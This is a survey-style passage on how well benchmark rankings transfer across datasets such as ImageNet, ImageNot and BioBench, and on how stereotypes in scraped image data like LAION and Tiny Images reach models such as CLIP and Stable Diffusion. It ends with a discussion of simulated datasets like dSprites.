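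To build ImageNot, Salaudeen and Hardt listed the nouns in LAION-5B's captions, removed those that belong to an ImageNet class, and kept classes such as "cleats" and "batter". They chose images by using RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text, to compare captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels. A classifier could tell ImageNot's images from ImageNet's 97% of the time. The separation is incomplete, however, because LAION had used CLIP to filter the images and Salaudeen and Hardt used it again to choose the final classes.

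They then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. They fixed the number of training runs per network in advance, because someone who knows the expected order might keep adjusting a network until it ranks where expected. They allowed a wider search only if a network failed to train at all.

The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but their relative gains were almost the same. The best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the correlation between the relative gains on the two datasets was 0.99 across all nine designs.

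Label errors can lower models' scores without changing their ranking. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and no network matches a wrong label. A network with true accuracy $a$ then scores $(1-\varepsilon)a$. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking and the ratios stay the same. This may partly explain why the relative gains agree so well, although ImageNot's classes could also be harder. The calculation fails if some models are better than others at reproducing the labellers' mistakes. For example, ReImageNet's corrected labels raised the scores of multimodal language models much more than those of supervised models, although Guo found that they barely changed the ranking of 103 classifiers on ImageNet-Hard.

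ImageNot is strong evidence that the main advances in network design were not specific to ImageNet's classes or its careful labelling. The exact match in order is a little less impressive, because most of the nine designs were milestones and AlexNet was far behind the rest. Salaudeen and Hardt also acknowledge that networks of similar ability can have overlapping error bars, so a different training run might have swapped two neighbours in the ranking.

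The experiment also ranks designs rather than finished models. ImageNot was as good as ImageNet for comparing designs, but when Salaudeen and Hardt reused the trained networks for CIFAR-10 and retrained only the last layer, the networks trained on ImageNet did notably better than those trained on ImageNot.

### New domains

Ecologists need models for images that look nothing like a typical web photograph. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) combines nine public ecology tasks, with 3.1 million images in total, including pressed plants, microscope images of plankton, camera-trap photos of animals and drone footage of Kenyan wildlife. Stevens kept 46 pretrained models fixed and, for each task, trained only a simple classifier on the vectors each model produced.

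ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in models' average ecology scores. Spearman's $\rho$, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.55 for all models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. In another passage of the paper, it falls from 0.82 to 0.55 instead, so the exact values are uncertain.

Stevens's abstract says that ImageNet misranks 30% of the models above 75%, but his calculation is about pairs of models. If a share $D$ of all pairs is in the opposite order on the two benchmarks, then Kendall's $\tau$, which Guo also used, equals $1-2D$, so that

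$$D = \frac{1-\tau}{2}.$$

Stevens put Spearman's $\rho$ into this formula and got $(1-0.42)/2$, or 29%. Kendall's $\tau$ is usually smaller than $\rho$, so the true share is probably higher, about 36% if the two sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution. In that case, the model with the higher ImageNet score would be the better ecology model about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

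ImageNot and BioBench can both be right, because they compare different things. One difference is the size of the gaps between the models' scores. Height predicts weight quite well among all adults but hardly at all among people between 180 and 182 centimetres tall. Similarly, a correlation falls when it covers only models with similar scores, even if ImageNet is as informative as before. In BioBench, the correlation falls from 0.55 for all 46 models to 0.42 for the strong ones, which is about what one would expect if the strong models' ImageNet scores were 70% as spread out as those of the full set. The 95% intervals also overlap a lot (0.45 to 0.64 for all the models and 0.15 to 0.65 for the strong ones). BioBench therefore shows that ImageNet is a weak guide for choosing between strong models, but it provides little evidence that ImageNet has become less informative as models have improved.

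The models also learned from different data, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt trained every design on the same images. BioCLIP 2, trained on pictures of living things, scored 80.0% on ImageNet and 41.7 on BioBench. DINOv2, a general-purpose model, matched it on BioBench but scored 86.7% on ImageNet. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt compares such models to students who have prepared for an exam to different degrees. He recommends training every model further on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Stevens does this only to a small extent, training simple classifiers while the networks stay fixed.

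Models trained on the same images can rank differently when they are tested on another kind of image. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods of self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from images without labels. All twelve used the same type of network and ImageNet's training images. The published ranks give a Spearman's $\rho$ with the original ImageNet order of 0.92 on ImageNetV2 but only about 0.6 on sketches of ImageNet's classes. DINO ranked first on ImageNet with 75.1% and eighth on sketches with 19.2%, while MoCo ranked third on ImageNet with 74.4% and first on sketches with 26.1%.

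Performance within ecology isn't a single skill either. DINOv2 and AIMv2 tie on ImageNet at 86.7%, but DINOv2 has the higher BioBench average, 41.7 to 36.9. AIMv2 still wins three of the nine tasks, including both tasks on recognising animal behaviour, so which model is better depends on whether someone wants to identify plants or recognise behaviour. ImageNet rankings are still of some use, since SigLIP 2 leads on both benchmarks when the best models of each family are compared. A large lead on ImageNet is some evidence of better performance in ecology, but a lead of a point or two is very little evidence.

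Model rankings on language benchmarks can be even less stable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models typically move six or seven places between a commonsense benchmark and practical tasks.

### Which conclusions a score supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a framework for such questions from psychological testing, where intelligence tests raise similar problems. In their view, validity belongs to a particular conclusion drawn from a benchmark score, not to the benchmark itself, and each further conclusion needs further assumptions.

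| Type of inference | Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do as well on new data from the same source | Independent, random and sufficiently many test examples |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Stable results across related problems, data and metrics |
| Conceptualization | It is this good at the task itself, such as image classification | A problem, dataset and metric that capture the task |
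| Predictability | No model could do better | Diverse models, enough data and all the relevant features |
| Decision | People should use the score in a certain way | A rule that reflects costs and benefits, is fair and does no wider harm |

ImageNetV2 mainly tests generalization, while ImageNot and BioBench test extrapolation. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that, for ImageNet, extrapolation fails for absolute scores but works for rankings. They also doubt that the contest's original metric captures the task well. Under that metric, a model had five guesses per image, so the answers "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer counted as fully correct.

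Their conclusion about rankings is reasonable for everyday photographs but too broad for images in general. BioBench is one reason. Another is that they describe a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues as finding near-perfect agreement between rankings, while Salaudeen and Hardt, who have good reason to welcome that result, say the study's rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older datasets.

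Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that test images can hardly ever support a claim about real-world accuracy. Most image datasets are quota samples, meaning that their makers decide how many images each class should have and then fill the classes with whatever they can find. Such a sample is reliable only if selection within each class is close to random, which nobody can check without a random sample for comparison. Goldman and Tsotsos apply the same identity that Meng used for election surveys. If the correlation between an image's selection and the model's success on it is around 0.1, testing on half of all possible images is no more accurate than testing on 100 random ones. No dataset will ever include half of all possible images, and researchers cannot estimate the correlation from the test set alone.

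For absolute accuracy, this is hard to answer. But Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to cases where someone must show that a failure rate is below some threshold, and choosing between two models requires less. Let $d$ be 1 for an image that only model A gets right, −1 for one that only model B gets right, and 0 for all others. By the same identity, the error in A's measured lead is

$$\rho_d \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_d,$$

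where $f$ is the share of all images in the test set, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of $d$, and $\rho_d$ is the correlation between $d$ and selection. Choosing easy images raises both scores, but it affects $\rho_d$ only if easy images favour one of the models. The order is correct as long as this error is smaller than A's true lead.

This reply is weaker than a proof, because $\rho_d$ can't be estimated from the test set either. ImageNetV2 and ImageNot suggest that $\rho_d$ is usually small for networks trained on the same photographs. BioBench and the sketches suggest that it can be large enough to matter when the domain changes or the models were trained on different data.

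Random samples are sometimes available, as Goldman and Tsotsos acknowledge. A hospital could test models on every X-ray it took last year, if it assumes that next year's will be similar. If model A alone is right on 10% of such images and model B alone on 5%, about 460 random images would be enough to detect A's five-point lead 80% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one in 10,000 images would take about 30,000 random images without a failure. That limit is the strictest level in the international standard for safety parts used only occasionally.

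## How stereotypes pass from scraped data into models

Scraped data can pass stereotypes to a model by several routes, which is one reason two models with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes about people. The word list behind the searches may contain slurs, which then become labels. One group may appear in far more pictures than another. Certain words may also appear more often in captions for pictures of a particular group, whatever the group's size. These faults need different remedies. A curator can delete slurs from the list and even out the number of pictures per group, but a dataset with as many women as men can still show mostly men among its angry faces.

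### Offensive categories

WordNet includes insults, and Tiny Images used its nouns as labels, so insults became categories. In 2020 Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in Ireland, found racist and misogynistic labels in the collection, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word, and that other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". The collection also contained photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent.

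Torralba, Fergus and Freeman apologised and took the dataset offline. In a statement that The Next Web (2020) quotes, they attributed the labels to the automated collection. They did not expect that they could clean the dataset by hand, because it was so large and its images were too small to recognise easily. Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels* adds that they will not put it back online and have asked researchers to delete existing copies.

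A photograph cannot show whether the police suspect somebody, so a label like "rape suspect" would be a problem even if nobody found it offensive. A model trained on such a category can only learn what the people in those pictures look like.

ImageNet also took its categories from WordNet. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues mention problematic categories in its "person" branch and cite a 2020 paper by Yang, Qinami and colleagues on filtering that branch and balancing the people in it. Filtering removes the problematic categories, and balancing changes how many people from each group appear in the rest. Jia Deng and Li Fei-Fei worked on both the 2020 paper and the original ImageNet paper.

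Curators can prune ImageNet this way because it has a finite list of categories. LAION's collections use captions from the web, so any word can appear. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) estimated how much hateful text these captions contain. They ran a language program called Pysentimiento on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. It scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in LAION-2B-en, the larger dataset.

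The program mislabels some captions. For example, a plea to tell a man to burn his trousers scored 0.517 for aggression, just above the usual threshold of 0.5. Such errors matter less when comparing the two datasets, because they affect both. But LAION also used a lower CLIP cut-off for the larger dataset, so the increase may come from looser filtering rather than size.

### Who appears in LAION-400M

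Captions in web datasets rarely give anyone's gender or race, so Girrbach and colleagues automatically labelled the people in their whole copy of LAION-400M. A detection program drew a box around each person it found, 276,824,258 boxes in all. They dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images. One person checked the boxes in 200 images and found no errors in 82.5% of the images. In 10%, a box surrounded something that was not a person, and in 7.5% at least one person had no box.

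To label gender, they used three multimodal language models to sort three million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" (people of different genders) and "unclear". They selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all with the same answer from all three models, and used most of them to train a smaller, faster classifier, which then labelled the whole dataset. The classifier got 97.2% right on boxes held back from this selection, but that test was fairly easy because the three models had given the same answer for most of those boxes. On two independent datasets, it scored 95% and 90%.

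The procedure for race and ethnicity was similar, with seven groups plus "unclear". To find enough examples of each group, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for related countries and terms, then again kept only the pictures on which the three models agreed. The classifier matched 87.4% of the labels in its test set.

Two people then labelled 648 images independently. For race and ethnicity, the average agreement between a person and the classifier was a Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.638, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.654, so the classifier did about as well as a second person, but perceived race has no firm ground truth to check either against. For gender, the people and the classifier never confused men with women. They disagreed mainly where the classifier chose a gender and people chose "unclear".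 The classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden, which could bring stereotypes into the labels.

By these labels, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, so men make up about 55% of the boxes labeled as either. Only 17% of the images show both men and women. White people account for about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear racial label, so White people make up at least about 56% of the boxes that have one.

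### Two classifiers and LAION-5B

The audit of LAION-5B by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues shows how much such counts depend on the tool. They extracted 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels from the images they could still download, and ran two widely used programs, FairFace and DeepFace, on each face. FairFace labelled 57 to 61% of the faces male, depending on the part of the dataset, while DeepFace labelled over 70% male.

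The gap of about ten points is roughly twenty times the audit's margin of sampling error, so more faces would not narrow it. The programs' published accuracies do not explain it either. FairFace's reported gender accuracy is 94% and DeepFace's is 97.44%, both measured on other photographs. If a program misclassifies men and women at the same rate, its errors move the result towards 50%, but at these accuracies by less than two points. At least one program must be making many more mistakes on LAION's faces, or mostly mistaking one gender for the other. If 60% of the faces are really male and DeepFace recognises every man, it would have to label a quarter of the women as men to arrive at 70%.

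The programs' race labels also differ. FairFace labeled more faces as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did. Black women were rarer in DeepFace's labels than one would expect from the numbers of women and Black people, but slightly more common than expected in FairFace's. Both programs are least accurate on race. On FairFace's own benchmark, FairFace labels race correctly for 93.7% of White faces but only 75.4% of others, and DeepFace does so for 68% of all faces.

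Some findings hold with both programs. Men outnumber women, White faces make up 50 to 60% of the total, and people aged 20 to 39 dominate. The women tend to be younger than the men. In FairFace's estimates, there are relatively more women below 30 and more men above it. DeepFace's estimates show the same pattern with the dividing line at 40, probably because it gives higher ages in general. The agreement is reassuring, although both programs may share the same faults, as Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge.

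Dominguez-Catena and colleagues judge most of these shares against an equal split between groups, though they concede that no single mix is best for every purpose. Whether an unequal split is a dataset bias depends on the intended population, which LAION never named. The choice of population hardly matters for the shares of men and women, since about half of nearly any large population is female. It matters a lot for race, because no real country is split equally between six racial categories.

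### Words and expressions that accompany one group

A dataset that represents groups in equal numbers can still associate one of them with crime or anger. Girrbach and colleagues collected all images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and excluded those in which the group was unclear or mixed. They then compared each group's share of the remaining images with its share of the whole dataset.

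| Group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes. If a group made up 2% of all the pictures, a 206% increase would bring it to about 6% of the pictures with crime words. If White people made up 60% of all the pictures, a 22% decrease would bring them to about 47% of those with crime words, so they could still be the largest group in that set.

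The tone of the captions differs in a similar way. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The highest rate was 40%, for people the classifier labelled Middle Eastern.

When a caption contains a crime word, the person in the picture may be a criminal, a victim, a lawyer or an actor in a crime series. The counts therefore do not measure how often captions accuse anyone. The association can do harm in any of these cases, because a model trains on the image and caption without an explanation of the person's role.

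The figure for Middle Eastern people needs more caution than the others. Girrbach and colleagues found training pictures for their classifier by searching captions for countries and related terms. If many of those pictures came from war reporting, the classifier may have learned to associate uniforms or ruined buildings with Middle Eastern people, and would then overcount them alongside words about violence. The two human annotators also often disagreed about this group. Misclassification could inflate the 206% figure, but it would have to be very large to account for a tripling.

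For facial expressions in LAION-5B, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used a measure called Ducher's Z. Let $p_g$ be the share of faces that belong to group $g$, $p_y$ the share with expression $y$, and $p_{gy}$ the share with both. If group and expression were independent, $p_{gy}$ would be $p_g p_y$. It can never be larger than the smaller of $p_g$ and $p_y$. When the two appear together more often than under independence, Z gives the fraction of the way from independence to that maximum:

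$$Z = \frac{p_{gy} - p_g p_y}{\min(p_g, p_y) - p_g p_y}.$$

Suppose that 60% of the faces are male and 5% are angry. Under independence, 3% of all faces would be both. The most possible is 5%, if every angry face were male. The audit reports a Z of 0.42 for men and anger, so the share of angry men is

$$0.03 + 0.42 \times (0.05 - 0.03) = 0.0384,$$

and men make up $0.0384/0.05$, or about 77%, of the angry faces. In this example, 6.4% of men look angry and 2.9% of women do. The 77% doesn't depend on how common anger is, as long as angry faces are rarer than men. It does depend on the share of men. With 70% men, the same Z would mean that about 83% of the angry faces are male.

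If two things appear together less often than they would if they were independent, Z is negative and can fall as low as −1, which usually means that they never occur together. For women among Middle Eastern faces, Z was −0.32 according to FairFace. That is 32% fewer women than independence would predict, provided that the dataset's shares of women and of Middle Eastern people add up to less than 100%.

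Dominguez-Catena and colleagues repeatedly resampled their set of faces and put the Z for angry men between 0.40 and 0.43. This interval accounts only for sampling error. The expression labels came from another program, Emo-AffectNet, which correctly labels 66.4% of the test images in the AffectNet dataset. Programs of this kind learn from labelled faces that often have the same skew. In AffectNet's own training images, FairFace labels about 72% of the angry faces male, although men make up just under half of the total. The same formula gives a Z of about 0.44 for these images, nearly the value found in LAION-5B. LAION's photographs may really show more angry men, but the program's training data may also make it more likely to label a man's face angry.

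### From co-occurrence to model bias

These counts don't show that a model learns the associations. Girrbach and colleagues tested this by comparing the data with the models trained on them, using thousands of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner".

To measure bias in the data for a given word, they take every caption that contains the word and keep those whose picture shows only women or only men. The measure is the share of these pictures that show women. If 850 of 1,000 such pictures for "nurse" showed women, the value would be 0.85. They use only words that appear at least 100 times, which leaves 2,261 words from one published list and 356 from another.

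The measure for CLIP uses the cosine similarity between a word's vector and the vectors of a set of test pictures. With $F$ as the pictures of women and $M$ as the pictures of men, the bias for a word $c$ is

$$d(c) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c) - \operatorname{mean}_{x\in M}\cos(x,c)}{\operatorname{sd}_{x\in F\cup M}\cos(x,c)}.$$

Suppose the average similarity to "nurse" is 0.22 for pictures of women and 0.20 for pictures of men, and the standard deviation over all the pictures is 0.02. Then $d$ is 1, which means that pictures of women are on average one standard deviation closer to the word than pictures of men. A negative $d$ means that pictures of men are closer.

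The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with "a picture of a" followed by each word and counted how many of the resulting people looked female. They aimed for 100 images per word from each of two versions of the model, counting only images with exactly one recognisable man or woman.

Bias in the data predicted bias in both kinds of model quite well. With the longer word list, a linear fit to the data bias explained 71% of the variance in CLIP's bias when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other sets of pictures. It explained 63% and 64% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more. The shorter word list gave weaker results, probably because many of its adjectives often describe things other than people.

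These percentages measure how well the data predict which words lean more towards women than others. They do not show that 60 to 70% of the bias in a model comes from the data. If a model doubled every imbalance in its training data, for example, a straight line would still fit perfectly. Individual words can also deviate considerably from the line, since even with a fit of 64%, the typical error is 60% as large as the spread between words.

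A good fit also does not prove that the captions caused the bias. Nurses are mostly women in films, newspapers and hospitals, so a model trained on a different collection of web pictures might show the same bias. To separate LAION's influence from that of the wider culture, someone would have to change the co-occurrences in the data and train a new model, which Girrbach and colleagues did not do. The evidence for Stable Diffusion is even less direct, because its training images came from LAION-5B instead of LAION-400M, and it processes prompts with a text network from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are not public. One of the language models used to label the data also classified the gender of the generated people, so shared errors could make the match look better than it is.

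Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. Having so few examples of these groups makes them easy to misrepresent and makes it hard to measure what a model has learned about them.

### Changing the data and training again

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, ran the missing kind of experiment on a much smaller problem, recognising seven facial expressions. They started from AffectNet, whose faces come from internet searches, and used FairFace's labels to build versions with equal numbers of each group. They then added bias in controlled amounts. In one series, they changed the share of women, or of White people, equally across all expressions, and in another, only among the happy faces. In a third, they changed it in opposite directions among the angry and sad faces. At the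 extreme, every angry face was a woman's and every sad face a man's, or the reverse.

For each kind of group, all the datasets were the same size and had the same number of faces per expression, so neither could explain a difference between models. The researchers trained 198 models, three for each setting. Each was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

Skewed expressions affected the models much more than unequal group sizes did. Across all experiments, a standard measure of skew between expressions had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.70 with seven measures of unfair predictions. The strongest correlation was with how much the distribution of a model's answers differs between groups, for example when it labels one group angry more often. For unequal group sizes, the correlations were between -0.15 and 0.15.

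Unequal group sizes matter more than they appear to in the pooled experiments, because most of the datasets varied something else. In the series that varied only group sizes, inequality in size correlated at 0.83 with the gap in recognition accuracy between groups. Too few faces from a group therefore seem to make a model worse at recognizing that group's expressions, while skewed expressions change which emotions it assigns to the group. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend avoiding skewed expressions before trying to make group sizes perfectly equal. They also found that bias in the training data made the models less accurate overall, with up to 5% more errors in the gender experiments.

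The results for race are less precise. The test set has 3,488 faces, and if its mix matches that of the training images, it includes only about 32 Middle Eastern faces for each expression. If a model recognises 60% of such faces, chance alone moves the measured rate by about nine points in a typical sample. The largest gap between any two of five such groups will therefore look substantial even for a fair model, and the race experiments did have high bias scores at every setting, including the balanced one.

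OpenAI found by accident that filtering training data can strengthen a stereotype. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, it used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. To check the filters, it trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the unfiltered version produced mostly men for the prompt "a ceo", and the filtered version almost only men.

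Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests two possible reasons for the difference: the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have flagged too many pictures of women. The filters were deliberately strict, and most of the pictures they removed did not break OpenAI's rules.

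The shift in the captions looks too small to explain the result for "a ceo". If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. The filters may have removed pictures of women in business clothes at a much higher rate, or the generator may have exaggerated the change. OpenAI gives no counts for that prompt, so the example may also have been unusually strong.

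Its remedy was a version of the dataset-guessing game from Torralba and Efros. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered data, using equally many of each. If the classifier gives a picture an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, pictures like it are four times as common there, so that picture gets a weight of 4 in training:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

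This estimates $1/s(x)$, the weight that undoes a selection function, up to a constant. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier to find broad kinds of pictures that had become too rare, because a strong one could have learned the filter's exact rule instead. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values.

Reweighting restores the balance of the unfiltered data, including any stereotypes in it. For the next model, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, it loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material, which let more pictures of women through and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

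Both experiments show that changing the data changes the model, which the comparison of LAION with CLIP could not show. But neither experiment altered the co-occurrences in a web-scale dataset while keeping everything else the same, so how much these co-occurrences affect CLIP or Stable Diffusion remains unknown.

### Whether models exaggerate the data

If women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those in the generated pictures, the model seems to have made the imbalance worse, which researchers call bias amplification. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) ask why a model that learns to imitate its data would do this, and conclude that most of the apparent amplification comes from an unfair comparison.

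They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. For each one, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions mention it and generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training pictures and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones, amplification is

$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|.$$

For the engineers this gives $40 - 25$, or 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points, excluding those that leaned towards men in one set and women in the other.

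But about 60% of the training captions state a gender, while none of the prompts do. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training pictures of female mechanics, 68% have a caption that states the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Women appear in 40% of the engineer pictures with gendered captions, but in only 10% of those with neutral captions. Since the prompt "an engineer" is also neutral, the comparable share of women in the training data is 10%.

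Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in steps. They removed the gendered captions, chose the 500 captions most similar to each prompt, or did both. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
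| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure makes the model look better than it is, because many captions specify a gender, and the model drew that gender 98% of the time. For prompts taken only from captions without gender words, the figure is 2.05 points, which is still small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

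The remaining 4.35 points also vary a lot with the prompt's wording. With similar captions and no gender words, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". For attorneys, the portrait prompt produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, so a study that used only one of these prompts could find a skew toward either gender, depending on the prompt.

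Seshadri and colleagues explain the cause convincingly, but their argument changes little for users. Someone who types "engineer" still gets 10% women, although 25% of the engineers in the dataset are women. The argument also suggests that Girrbach and colleagues' measure of data bias might predict the generated pictures better if it counted only gender-neutral captions. It includes captions with gender words, although their prompts for Stable Diffusion had none.

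### Larger datasets and stricter filters

Some developers hope that a larger dataset will dilute its worst content. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* with 14 CLIP models trained on either LAION-400M or the English part of LAION-5B. They showed each model 597 standardised portraits of people who had consented, all with neutral expressions and wearing the same grey T-shirt. For each portrait, the model divided its probability among eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

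With more data, the models became less likely to choose the apes. The probability of "criminal" rose in larger models, by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, but fell in smaller ones, by 20% and 47% respectively.

These probabilities react strongly to tiny changes. If $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between a portrait and label $j$, the label's probability is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{100c_j}}{\sum_k e^{100c_k}}.$$

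An increase of 0.01 in a label's similarity makes that label 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, and an increase of 0.005 makes it 65% more likely relative to them. Changes this small can alter which label a system chooses, but they may also differ between two training runs on the same data.

The evidence on model size is also limited. Only three of the network designs that Birhane and colleagues list come in versions for both datasets, and only one of these is large, so the contrast between large and small models depends on that one design. Their 2023 paper reported a simpler pattern, in which the tendency to label faces "criminal" doubled for Black women and quintupled for Black men as the data grew. The later results make it unlikely that this pattern holds generally.

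*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) made a much wider comparison, of 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. It measured how much closer one group is than another to pleasant words and pictures, with nearly the same formula as Girrbach and colleagues' $d(c)$. The choice of dataset predicted the scores, but dataset size, the number of parameters and the network design did not significantly predict them. Scores were lowest for a collection of 12 million pairs whose makers had replaced people's names with a general word for a person. They were highest, by 0.61 standard deviations, for datasets that a neural network had filtered for quality.

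Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for quality makes social bias worse. Their figures support this less clearly than they appear to, because 8 of the 26 tests do not involve people. These tests measure whether a model associates flowers with pleasant things more than insects, or musical instruments more than weapons, and the regression pools them with the tests on race, gender and age. Scores on these 8 tests rise with performance on ordinary tasks, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.82, so a filter that simply produced better models would raise the pooled score. For gender, the correlations with performance were negative or insignificant, except possibly in the tests that used only pictures. Where they were negative, better models associated women with pleasant things less strongly.

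*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) did report an effect of dataset size. The larger the dataset, the more closely the structure of CLIP's judgements about faces resembled that of people's. This is compatible with Ghate and colleagues' result, because a model's biases can become more like people's without getting stronger on average.

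In all these comparisons, datasets of different sizes also differ in their sources and filters. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to draw random subsets of different sizes from one collection, apply the same filter to each, and train the same network several times on each.

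## Simulated benchmarks with a known generating process

It is much easier to change one property of a dataset while keeping the rest fixed when a program generates every example from chosen inputs. The program records these inputs, which gives exact labels, and it can generate as many new examples as the computing budget allows. The population is everything the program can produce from the permitted inputs. Thiyagalingam, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Scientific Machine Learning Benchmarks*, note that scientists often train models on simulated data because experimental data are hard to label, but they warn that a simulation may not represent the real data.

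### dSprites and the search for causes

dSprites, a dataset from the AI company DeepMind, consists of small black-and-white pictures that each show one shape. The program that drew them varied five properties: the shape (square, ellipse or heart), 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The dataset has one picture for every combination, which makes

$$3 \times 6 \times 40 \times 32 \times 32 = 737{,}280$$

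pictures. It is therefore the whole population, with a selection function of 1 everywhere. No property predicts another, so a model can't use position as a shortcut for shape. A researcher who wants to study such a shortcut can create one of known strength, for instance by deleting the 122,880 pictures with a heart in the left half.

A model cannot always recover the exact label from the picture. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no model can tell which of the four matching orientations the program used.

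*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) used dSprites and six other datasets to test whether a network can learn, without labels, the factors that generated its pictures. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which is called disentangled if changing one factor, such as the size of the shape, changes only one number. Several research groups had published methods meant to achieve this.

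Locatello and colleagues first prove that no method can do it for every dataset. A simple case shows why. Suppose a program draws two independent causes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, from standard bell curves and makes a picture from them. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A second program could draw $u_1$ and $u_2$, convert them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$, and then make the picture. Both programs produce each picture equally often, so no one can tell from the pictures alone which pair is the real one. But changing $u_1$ alone changes both $z_1$ and $z_2$, so a list that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent, continuous causes. A method can still succeed if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

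To test whether existing methods had such luck, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 networks, one for each combination of six methods, six strengths of the method's main setting, 50 random starting points and the seven datasets. They then calculated six published scores of disentanglement. These scores require many true labels or the full generating process, so such studies rely on datasets like dSprites.

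The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and setting together explained 59%. The other 41% came from the random starting point, so a lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Someone without labels can't tell which runs were lucky. Locatello and colleagues took the method and setting that scored best on one dataset and used them on another. The resulting network was at least as good as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, or 54.9% when they also switched to a different score.

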